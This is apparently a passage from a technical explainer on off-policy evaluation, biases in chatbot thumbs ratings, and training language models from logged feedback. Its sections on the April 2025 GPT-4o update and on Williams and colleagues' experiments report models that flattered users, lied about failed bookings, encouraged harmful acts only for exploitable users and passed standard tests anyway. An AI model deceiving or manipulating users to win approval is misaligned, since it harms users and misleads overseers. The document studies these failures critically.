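| 0.10 | 0.09 | 10 | 11.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 1.20 |

Overestimating a propensity does less damage than underestimating it. A fitted value of 0.03 instead of 0.02 lowers the average to 0.4. But searching for the highest estimate will favour actions whose fitted propensities are too low.

The mean weight can reveal the problem, because its expected value in the last row is 2 instead of 1. Dividing by the mean weight also corrects the estimate on a large log if the propensities are wrong by the same factor in every context.

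More data won't remove the bias unless it also improves the fitted model. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) proves a regret bound for choosing from a fixed list of policies using reconstructed propensities. The method combines a doubly robust estimate with a penalty on the mean squared weight. Its bound contains the usual margins of error, which shrink as the log grows, and separate terms for errors in the fitted models.

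Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, fitted propensities for four logs from tutoring software, the largest with 100,000 students. The action was the difficulty of an exercise, and solving a harder exercise earned a higher reward. They dropped one platform's first round because every student got the same exercise, and three rounds of another log because the propensity model fitted the choices badly. On held-out students, the best learned policies had self-normalized estimates 7% to 39% above those of the old policies.

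These gains are uncertain. Girard and colleagues used the same fitted propensities for training and evaluation, so an error in them could inflate the estimates in both. The context was an ability score calculated from each student's whole record, including later answers that a live system would not have yet. They also did not try the policies on students.

### Several logging policies

Systems change, so a long log often comes from several policies. IPS stays unbiased if each entry keeps the propensity of the policy that logged it and each of those policies covers the new one. Pooling usually works better. It replaces each entry's propensity with the average probability that all the logging policies gave the action, weighting each policy by its number of entries.

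Suppose that 100 ratings come from a policy that shows B 1% of the time and another 100 from a policy that shows it half the time, and that everyone likes B. If each rating is weighted using its own policy's propensity, ratings of B get weights of 100 and 2, and the estimate for "always B" has a variance of 50 per entry. Pooling the logs uses the average propensity, 0.255, so every rating of B gets a weight of about 3.9, and the variance per entry falls to 2.

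Pooling logs from several policies means that only one of them needs to have tried an action. But the operator has to keep the old policies, because the average requires each one's probability for actions that the others logged. Simple pooling also assumes that the mix of contexts stayed the same. The CRM bound requires independent entries, and they are not independent if the operator trained each policy on earlier ones.

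Girard and colleagues found that estimates can disagree when the policy changes. The platform Pix gave much easier exercises in early rounds than in the last one. IPS estimated the old policy's reward in the last round at 1.78, and the self-normalized estimate was 2.17, against a reference value of 1.98. These two estimates imply a mean weight of 0.82 instead of the expected 1, probably because the early rounds contained too few hard exercises, which have large weights. Pooling gave 2.13, so it did not solve the problem here.

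### What the old system knew but did not record

A log is *confounded* when an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the reward, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains.

Suppose half of a system's users are experts. A technical answer pleases 90% of experts and 30% of beginners, while a simple answer pleases 70% of both. The old system could tell the groups apart and showed the technical answer to 90% of experts and 10% of beginners, but the log doesn't record which users were experts. Each answer appeared half the time overall, so a model fitted to the log assigns both a propensity of 0.5. The IPS estimate for "always technical" then averages 0.84, because nine in ten people who saw that answer were experts. Its true reward is 0.6, which is worse than the simple answer's 0.7. Checking the mean weight wouldn't reveal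 the error, because its expected value is still 1.

If the system had recorded the probability it used, 0.9 or 0.1, the estimate would have averaged 0.6. These propensities give each of the few beginners who saw the technical answer nine times the weight of an expert, even though the log doesn't identify either group. Recording the true propensity when the system chooses therefore protects IPS against confounding in a way that fitting it later does not.

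If the true propensities are unknown, one can only ask how much a hidden factor might matter. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the worst value a policy could have if hidden factors had a limited influence on the old system's choices, and looks for the policy whose worst-case value is highest. If the true propensities in the example could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the log is compatible with a reward of 0.47 to 0.91 for "always technical" and 0.39 to 0.83 for "always simple". Both lower bounds are below the 0.77 that the old system earned, so a cautious operator would keep it.

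Athey and colleagues propose logging, with each answer shown, another answer that the system could have shown instead and the ratio of their probabilities. Each pair then works like a small randomized experiment with known probabilities, even if hidden factors shaped both answers. A chatbot would have to generate a second answer, which doubles the cost of the model calls. The method estimates the effect of a feature such as friendliness as it occurs in the system's own answers, but not the value of an arbitrary new policy.

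### Effective sample size

We can also calculate the effective sample size, a rough measure of how much data an estimate rests on, from the weights in the log:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the ten-rating example, "always B" has three weights of 5, so its effective sample size is 15²/75 = 3. The effective sample size is 7 for "always A" and 10 for the logging policy. The earlier figure of 2 for "always B" came from the expected squared weight instead.

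The effective sample size is misleading when coverage is missing. Suppose a new policy shows an untried answer C 99% of the time and otherwise follows the logging policy. Every logged weight is 0.01, so the effective sample size is still 10, although the log contains nothing about 99% of what the policy does. The mean weight of 0.01 shows that coverage is missing. Chapagain recommends reporting the effective sample size together with the largest weight and the probability the policy gives to untried actions.

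### Tests on real logs

In Criteo's banner log, the inverse propensity averaged 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. Even on one-product banners, the 99% intervals for plain IPS and doubly robust learning were too wide to show an improvement over the logging policy, though POEM clearly beat it. Lefortier and colleagues made all of these comparisons using offline estimates.

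In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), Saito, Matsutani and colleagues released logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which randomly switched between two policies for seven days in November 2019. One policy picked items uniformly at random. The other used *Thompson sampling*, which favours items that probably have the highest click rate given the clicks so far. Researchers can use either log to estimate the other policy's click rate, then check the estimate against the measured rate.

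Across all items, the measured rates were 0.35% for the uniform policy and 0.50% for Thompson sampling. Gupta and colleagues found average errors of 11% to 13% on ZOZOTOWN logs, which are small enough to tell such policies apart but far too large to detect a 1% improvement. The dataset also has weaknesses, because Saito and colleagues calculated the propensities by simulation and assume that a click depends only on an item and its position.

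Criteo typically wants to detect improvements of 1%. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) used the weights from a live test at Criteo to look for a clipping cap that would make this possible. Random error was low enough only with caps below 100, but the guaranteed limit on bias was low enough only with caps above 10²³. The weights could be enormous because each action was a ranking of several products.

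Clipping also removes reward from the actions that a new policy takes much more often than the old one, which are usually the ones its designers expect to do well. Gilotte and colleagues tried to estimate the missing reward. Self-normalizing a clipped estimate amounts to assuming that the clipped part has the same average reward as the rest. Their new estimators apply this assumption within individual contexts instead of across all users, because some groups of users click or buy far more than others. They compared the estimates with results from live A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or the new system.

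Many published gains have had no such check. POEM's improvement of more than 30% in the Bloomberg pilot, for example, was an offline estimate from about 500 test entries. The main studies on real logs compare as follows:

| Log | Propensities | Compared with live results? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing ad reserves | Recorded | Yes |
| Netflix artwork | Recorded | Yes |
| Criteo product rankings, 2018 | Known | Yes |
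| Criteo banner designs, 2025 | Known | Yes |
| ZOZOTOWN | Simulated | Yes |
| Criteo banners, 2016 | Recorded | No |
| Bloomberg answers | Recorded | No |
| Tutoring software | Fitted afterwards | No |

Importance weights can also make live tests more efficient, according to *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025). If the two systems being compared often take the same actions, responses from users assigned to one also provide evidence about the other.

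## What do thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measure?

Importance weights correct for which answers the old system showed, but using them means taking the feedback itself as given. That is a large assumption for a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because users rate very few answers and choose which ones to rate.

### Who presses the buttons

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. In about 36,000 turns of conversation, they gave about 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, on 0.6% of turns. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the users rated nothing. In Meta's chatbot, users can leave a heart by holding a finger on a message, and about 0.1% of messages get one (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

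To show how participation falls off, Stuart Sy of OpenAI asked a conference audience in 2026 who had used ChatGPT, then who had rated a response, filed a bug report and contacted support. Fewer hands went up each time. Arize, which hosted the conference, reports that message ratings capture "users willing to click". ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a summary of the same talk, describes a barbell pattern, in which people mostly rate extremely good or extremely bad experiences and leave milder annoyances unrated. For example, one ChatGPT personality kept bringing up goblins and trolls, and OpenAI could trace such faults through the corrections users typed into the chat.

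The buttons also limit what users can express. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which surveyed early ChatGPT users, found that the feedback features encourage simple comments on performance and offer no way to discuss what the system should be for.

People give feedback much more often when someone asks for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for clinical genetics in which participants were instructed to give feedback after each completed analysis. They submitted 96 reports for 111 conversations, far more than in Cider Chat, where about 2% of conversations got a rating. The trial's figure is not quite a response rate, because one analysis could span several conversations.

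*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest published set of chatbot ratings, 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The paper warns that rated interactions differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic ones. The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. If a better model makes fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer reasons to press thumbs-down for them, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common than before.

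### What users type instead

Many users react to an answer in their next message by writing "thank you" or "that's wrong", or by rephrasing the question, which *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counts as a sign that the first answer was unsatisfactory. These reactions are more common than ratings, and much more negative. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. About 17% contained negative feedback and 82% were neutral, which leaves about 1% for praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found praise in 1.25% of user messages and suggests that this is because satisfied users often just end the conversation.

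Four in five of Claude's ratings are positive, while nearly all the feedback in WildChat's follow-up messages is negative. The systems and users differ, but the contrast is a reason not to read either figure as the share of satisfied users.

Estimates of how much feedback users give depend heavily on who counts it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, using a broad definition that includes requests for information the answer left out. They found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%), whereas *WildReward* found 18% in the same collection. They agreed well with each other about what was feedback, but an automatic labeller, GPT-4o-mini, found only 36% of it, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Satisfaction is even harder to judge. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that in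 one validation test, human annotators agreed on the quality of an interaction barely more often than chance would predict.

Leaving without comment is the most common reaction and the hardest to interpret, since satisfied users and users who have given up may both do it. Copying an answer is also ambiguous, because people copy code both to use it and to show someone what is wrong with it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small model on its users' reactions, therefore gives no score for silence, moving on, or thanks that seem to be for the effort rather than the result.

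### The user's choice comes after the system's

Two selections decide whether a rating enters the log. The system chooses an answer y to the question x, and then the user chooses whether to rate it:

chance of a rating = π0(y|x) · q(x, y, satisfaction)

The system can record the first factor, the propensity, but nobody records the second, q, because it is a decision in the user's head. IPS divides only by the propensity.

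An invented example shows how much damage this can do. A chatbot answers questions in one of two styles, chosen by coin flip, and uses each style for 10,000 questions. Among users who rate an answer, the satisfied ones press thumbs-up and the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of them who rate | 1% | 4% |
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 200 |
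| Dissatisfied users | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of them who rate | 5% | 2% |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 100 |
| Positive share of ratings | 23% | 67% |

Style A satisfies more people, but B has almost three times the share of positive ratings. Perhaps B is chatty and the people who like it tend to leave ratings, while A is terse and gets most of its ratings from people it annoyed.

The propensities are correct, at 0.5 for every answer, but they don't help. On the rated entries, the self-normalized estimates are 23% for "always A" and 67% for "always B". The mean weights are 0.93 and 1.07, close enough to 1 to look reassuring. But on a log of rated answers, the mean weight reflects only how often users rate one policy's answers compared with the other's, and here the two rates are similar, at 2.6% and 3%.

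More ratings don't help either. For style A, the log tells us that 0.6% of answers get a thumbs-up and 2% get a thumbs-down. Write s for the share of satisfied users, and a and d for the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user rate:

s · a = 0.006

(1 - s) · d = 0.02

These are two equations with three unknowns. Since a and d can't exceed 1, s could be anything from 0.6% to 98% for style A and from 2% to 99% for style B. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, at 2.6% for A and 3% for B, the same log would mean that A satisfies 23% of users and B satisfies 67%. We can't tell from the log whether these figures or the ones in the table are right, just as we couldn't tell from a log without answer C whether users would like C.

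An extra assumption can supply the missing information, but only if it is true. Suppose style has no effect on rating habits, so that a and d are the same for A and B. The four equations then have four unknowns and a single solution, in which A satisfies 18% of users and B satisfies 59%, but this ranking is still wrong.

The problem is milder if whether a user rates depends only on things the log records. Suppose 4% of phone users and 1% of desktop users rate, regardless of what they thought of the answer. We can measure both rates by counting and give each desktop rating four times the weight of a phone rating. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*. When whether a user rates depends on satisfaction, the data are *missing not at random*, and estimating q would require knowing how many satisfied users didn't rate.

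### What a random survey would add

An operator can find this out by picking answers at random and asking the users who received them. The system then sets and records the probability of asking, like a propensity, so the second selection can be corrected in the same way as the first.

If 1,000 users of each style answer the survey, the estimates for A and B each have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The true difference of 10 points is about 4.5 times the standard error of the estimated difference. The survey also makes the voluntary ratings usable. Given that A satisfies 60% of users, the first equation gives a = 1% and the second gives d = 5%. Each thumbs-up for A therefore represents 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down represents 20 dissatisfied ones, as long as rating habits stay the same, though a new style would need a new survey.

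People can also ignore a survey. If 86.5% respond, as in the genetics trial, and 60% of respondents like A, the true share of all users who like it is between 52% and 65%, depending on what the others thought. For B, the range is 43% to 57%. The ranges overlap slightly, so even this response rate doesn't establish which one more users like, but they are far narrower than 0.6% to 98%. It would be hard to get so many replies from users of an ordinary chatbot, and Liu and colleagues note that asking for direct feedback can be disruptive.

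### What to do with unrated answers

Without a survey, a developer has to put something in the log for the 97% of answers with no rating. The table scores a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, and shows the average reward under each choice:

| Unrated answers count as | Style A | Style B | What this assumes about silent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing (left out) | 0.23 | 0.67 | As satisfied as those who rated |
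| Bad (0) | 0.006 | 0.020 | None satisfied |
| Neutral (0.5) | 0.493 | 0.505 | Half satisfied, with either style |
| Good (1) | 0.980 | 0.990 | All satisfied |
| True satisfaction | 0.60 | 0.50 | |

Every coding ranks B first. But among users who gave no rating, 61% of those who used A were actually satisfied, compared with 49% of those who used B. Nearly all the evidence in A's favour is therefore in the unrated answers, and any rule that gives all of these users the same score discards that evidence.

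The choice of coding also affects what a model learns. Counting silence as bad rewards the model for getting satisfied users to click, which is a different skill from satisfying them. Han and colleagues coded every answer without a heart as 0, and when they trained a chatbot hard on the resulting reward model, it began to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Counting silence as good trains the model to avoid complaints, which it can do well by giving bland answers. Counting silence as neutral gives nearly every logged answer a positive reward, so plain IPS will favour policies that copy the log, as it did with shifted losses.

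Leaving out unrated answers avoids guessing ratings that users never gave. But it still assumes that the users who rate answers are representative of all users, and it discards most of the log.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even if every user rated responses, the ratings would measure how satisfied people are when they press the button, and a developer would still have to ask whether that is worth maximizing. OpenAI faced this question with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

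OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

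OpenAI trains such models by letting them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

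This makes the ratings a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause. OpenAI describes no experiment that separates the new signal from the other changes. Ratings were also not new to its training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, mentions them as a regular way of shaping the model's behaviour and attributes the problem with the update to too much focus on short-term feedback.

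The tests before launch failed to detect the update's sycophancy. OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users and compared the results with the old version, using thumbs ratings among other measures. The users seemed to like it. But measuring approval can't show whether a model has learned to win approval through sycophancy, and OpenAI had no other test for that. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the favorable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

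### Experiments with approval as the goal

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same incentive in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round it talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the answers. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with KTO, a method that needs only single ratings and no comparisons between answers. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

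| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To report that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

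The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a further test of the therapy chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Averages hide this kind of failure, and this model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

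Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

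Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give good ratings to bad behaviour in these situations. The experiment therefore shows that a model will learn to behave badly where that earns good ratings, but not how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did no experiments with real users.

Sharma and colleagues have since looked for real users' conversations with Claude that could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

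A rating can only reflect harm that the user has noticed by the time of rating. When users had evidently acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not fit their values, often with signs of regret, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. But when users had evidently adopted a false belief, the share was above average, presumably because they did not know the belief was false.

This finding is subject to the same selection effect as every other result from voluntary ratings. If people in emotionally intense conversations press thumbs-up more readily when satisfied, the share of positive ratings would be high even if they were no more satisfied than anyone else. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers.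 On 360 artificial prompts, picking the answer it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it offers no real protection.

Other signals have similar side effects. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several signals for choosing chatbot responses. Favouring responses that were likely to get a reply produced the highest share of controversial messages, possibly because people answer when provoked. A signal that combined conversation length with expressions of joy cut that share from 17% to 8.5%. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. When they inspected the data, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

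Conversely, both *WildReward* and Han and colleagues report that users mark down justified refusals. This may matter little for a model's average rating, since Liu and colleagues found refusals in under 3% of responses, and about as often before praise as before criticism. But it matters a great deal for dangerous requests, where refusing may be the only acceptable answer.

### The case for using them

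Ratings are still useful, partly because they can be collected at scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and if users rate 0.6% of a billion answers, the developer gets six million ratings at almost no cost. Ratings also come from people with a real task and a stake in the result. Paid annotators follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgments may not reflect what users want. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that messages from real conversations covered a wider range of subjects than two widely used sets of annotated examples.

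Ratings also correlate with user retention, which companies care about. Han and colleagues compared new users of Meta's chatbot by their first-day ratings. Users whose share of thumbs-up was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week, while the same difference in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. They adjusted for first-day usage, but people who like chatbots may both rate generously and come back, so better answers aren't necessarily the cause. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual responses than heart or thumb ratings are.

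The case for using ratings is strongest for finding faults, because a complaint can be useful even if it is unrepresentative. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In an example from Sy's talk, an AI agent started with a single screenshot of a badly displayed image in ChatGPT's voice mode, then found similar complaints, the logs of those conversations, and finally the error in the code. Fixing that bug did not require knowing what share of users had seen it.

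## Can logged ratings train a language model without a reward model?

Logged ratings can train a language model without a reward model, but importance weights help mainly when the policy chooses from a small set of actions, such as a few prompts. A whole answer consists of hundreds of token choices, so its weight is usually either very large or close to zero. Most methods that learn directly from rated answers therefore drop the weights and use regression or classification.

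### The answer as an action

In fine-tuning, as *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* sets it out, the prompt is the context and the generated text is the action. For a chatbot, the context is the whole conversation so far, including any hidden instructions. The model writes an answer y one token at a time, so its propensity is a product over the T tokens:

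π0(y|x) = π0(y₁|x) · π0(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π0(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

These probabilities must come from the exact system that served the answer, including its sampling settings. Suppose a token has probability 0.8 and its only alternative has 0.2. At a *temperature* of 0.7, a common setting that favours likely tokens, the first token's probability becomes 0.88. If the log records 0.8 instead, the propensity of an answer with 20 such tokens will be too low by a factor of about 6.5.

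The software that serves a model and the software that trains it also compute slightly different probabilities. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls this mismatch inevitable in practical systems. *Advantage Matching* (2026) compared the two sets of probabilities over whole answers during training and found that the mean weight deviated from 1.

If the model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, the action includes that reasoning as well as the answer. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and that sum has too many terms to compute.

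### Length and the weight

An answer's weight is W = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T, where ρ_t is the ratio of the new model's probability for token t to the old model's. For a 500-token answer, the weight is about 145 if every ratio is 1.01 and about 0.007 if every ratio is 0.99.

Real ratios vary from token to token. Suppose each is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability under the old model, so that the mean weight is exactly 1, and that 60% of users like an answer whatever its weight. The last column gives the standard error of the IPS estimate from six million ratings:

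| Tokens per answer | Median weight | Mean squared weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 0.0005 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 145 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 21,000 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.00004 | 440 million | 6.6 |

Six million ratings are plenty for 500-token answers but useless for 2,000-token ones. With long answers, a typical log would also give an estimate far below the truth, because it would lack the rare answers with huge weights that bring the average weight up to 1. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *VESPO* that the variance of W grows exponentially with length.

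The log may also fail to cover the answers a new model would write. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step and give the rest a probability of zero. If a system keeps 50 tokens out of 100,000, almost every possible text has propensity zero. Most of those texts are gibberish, but some are sensible answers. If a new model gives 1% of its probability at each step to tokens that the old system excluded, only 0.7% of its 500-token answers contain none of those tokens and could therefore appear in the log. Applying the same cutoff to the new model helps, though the two models will still sometimes allow different tokens.

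### Replacing the weight

In training, the weight multiplies each answer's reward and gradient:

gradient = average of W · r · ∇log π(y|x)

Most remedies replace W with some function of it. The table shows what each rule does to the two 500-token answers with constant ratios:

| Rule | Multiplier | Ratio 1.01 per token | Ratio 0.99 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | W | 145 | 0.007 |
| Cap on the whole answer | min(100, W) | 100 | 0.007 |
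| Token-level weights | ρ_t for token t | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Length normalization | W^(1/T) | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Smooth damping | W² · exp(3(1 - W)) | 0.000 | 0.001 |

A cap removes more of a policy's expected reward as answers get longer. With per-token ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, a cap of 100 removes about 10% at 500 tokens and about 83% at 2,000.

Token-level weights are standard in GRPO, a widely used method for training reasoning models. GRPO stops rewarding a change once the token's ratio has moved too far from 1. The weight for one token corrects for the choice of that token, but not for how likely the new model was to write the text before it. Shen and colleagues describe such weights as a first-order approximation. The approximation replaces the product of the ratios with 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. For 500 ratios of 1.01, it gives 1 + 500 · 0.01 = 6, while the product is about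 145.

A method called GSPO normalizes for length by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, a 50-token answer and a 500-token answer both get a weight of 1.01, although their true weights are 1.6 and 145. This rule and the token-level one both keep every multiplier near 1, so they hardly correct for the difference between the two models.

Smooth damping, Shen and colleagues' own method, is shown here with their settings for answers that did better than average. It adjusts the weight of each whole answer, giving almost none to an answer whose probability has changed a lot. An answer that has become twice as likely counts a fifth as much as an unchanged one. This prevents any single answer from dominating the gradient, but the gradient is no longer that of the new model's expected reward.

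They tested the method on mathematics problems with automatically checked solutions. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it reached an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 59.1% for the best of three rival methods. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it tied with the best rival. Training stayed stable even when they generated the answers for 64 updates at a time, so that later updates used outdated answers. But those answers were still recent compared with a chatbot's logs. The method also compares several answers to the same question, whereas a user usually rates one.

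Another remedy is to keep the new model so close to the old one that the exact weights stay manageable. If the mean squared weight is held at 10, the token ratios can typically differ from 1 by about 7% in 500-token answers and 2% in 5,000-token ones. Staying close adds no bias to the estimate, but it limits the policies that training can reach. The rise in average reward can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward times the standard deviation of the weight. With a mean squared weight of 1.1, for example, the share of satisfied users can rise by at most 16 percentage points.

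### Choosing a prompt instead of writing an answer

Importance weights become practical again if the policy only chooses among a few options and a fixed language model does the writing. Suppose the policy picks an instruction a, and the model then writes answer y with probability m(y|x,a). The weight of the pair is

π(a|x) · m(y|x,a) / (π0(a|x) · m(y|x,a)) = π(a|x) / π0(a|x)

If the policy chooses only the prompt, the language model's own probabilities cancel in the importance weights, so the weights don't depend on the length of the answer. If the logging system picks uniformly among five prompts, no weight exceeds 5. With 10,000 ratings, the estimate for a prompt whose answers please 60% of users has a standard error of 0.016. The developer doesn't need the token probabilities, so this also works with a model available only through another company's interface.

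The same approach works for choosing among models, or among several candidate answers written by one model. In the second case, the candidates become part of the context, and the system picks one with a known probability. All the methods for small action spaces then apply, including CRM's variance penalty. However, the policy can only be as good as the best available option, and the language model itself is not trained.

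With 1,000 prompts, the weights become large again. Different prompts often lead to similar sentences, and Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* to reduce the weights. Their weight compares how often the two policies produce any sentence close to the logged one. This makes coverage easier to satisfy, because the old policy need only have produced something similar. A wider definition of "close" makes the policies overlap more and lowers the variance, but it adds bias because the sentences it groups together may earn different rewards.

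### Regression without weights

In 2024, Richemond, Tang and colleagues, in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed a way to train on single rated answers with no weights at all. Their method, *direct reward optimization* (DRO), starts from the usual goal of fine-tuning, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. The best policy for this goal has a known form:

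π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) - V(x)) / β)

Each answer's probability grows with its reward, and V(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for question x add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) - V(x) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

DRO trains the policy and a second network for V so that the two sides agree on the logged answers:

minimize ½ Σ (rᵢ - V(xᵢ) - β · log(π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)))²

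The equation holds for every answer, whoever wrote it, so nothing needs reweighting. Noise in individual ratings averages out as in any least-squares regression.

A small change from the reference model can improve the policy a lot. Suppose 60% of the reference model's answers please everyone and the rest please no one. With β = 1, the best policy pleases 80% of users, even though its good answers are only 1.3 times as likely as before and its bad ones half as likely.

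Like the update that Cao and colleagues studied in 2026, this is a regression that fits the policy instead of a reward model, so it is a realizable method. It finds the best policy if the networks can represent both π* and V and the log covers the answers. Richemond and colleagues proved that the solution is unique when the logging policy and the reference model can produce the same set of answers. A logging policy that excludes unlikely tokens breaks this condition unless the reference model excludes them too.

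V(x) also provides a baseline for each question. Cao and colleagues' method can't get this baseline from a single rated answer, but DRO's second network can estimate V from other, similar questions. However, if that network overfits the log and learns V(xᵢ) = rᵢ for every entry, the loss is already zero with the policy unchanged, so the model learns nothing from the ratings.

Leaving V out would bias the result, because a baseline's effect averages to zero only when the answers are sampled from the policy being trained. A single constant can replace V only if V is the same for every question. In Richemond and colleagues' tests, using one value for a whole batch instead of several lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%.

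### Thumbs as labels

KTO, introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Write ℓ for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is positive if training has made an answer more likely, and σ for the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. KTO gives each answer a score and maximizes the total:

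thumbs-up: σ(β(ℓ - z))

thumbs-down: σ(β(z - ℓ))

The reference point z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from π_ref. A developer can offset an imbalance between the two kinds of rating by giving each its own multiplier. σ flattens out, so an answer that has already moved a long way has little further influence.

*Binary classifier optimization* (BCO), a successor from 2025 by Jung and colleagues, uses the logarithm of the logistic function instead, which makes training an ordinary classification problem. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which builds on both methods, BCO also changes the reference point. KTO uses an average over other answers in the batch and replaces it with zero if it is negative, while BCO reduces bias by averaging over good and bad answers.

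The logarithm matters when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users like answer A and 80% like answer B. With the reference point held fixed, KTO's score for A is highest when A is as likely as possible, since 0.6 · σ(u) + 0.4 · σ(-u) keeps rising as u grows. The same is true of B, though its gradient is three times as large at the start. The classification loss is lowest at a finite u for each answer, log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for A and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for B. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, these values correspond to showing B 73% of the time.

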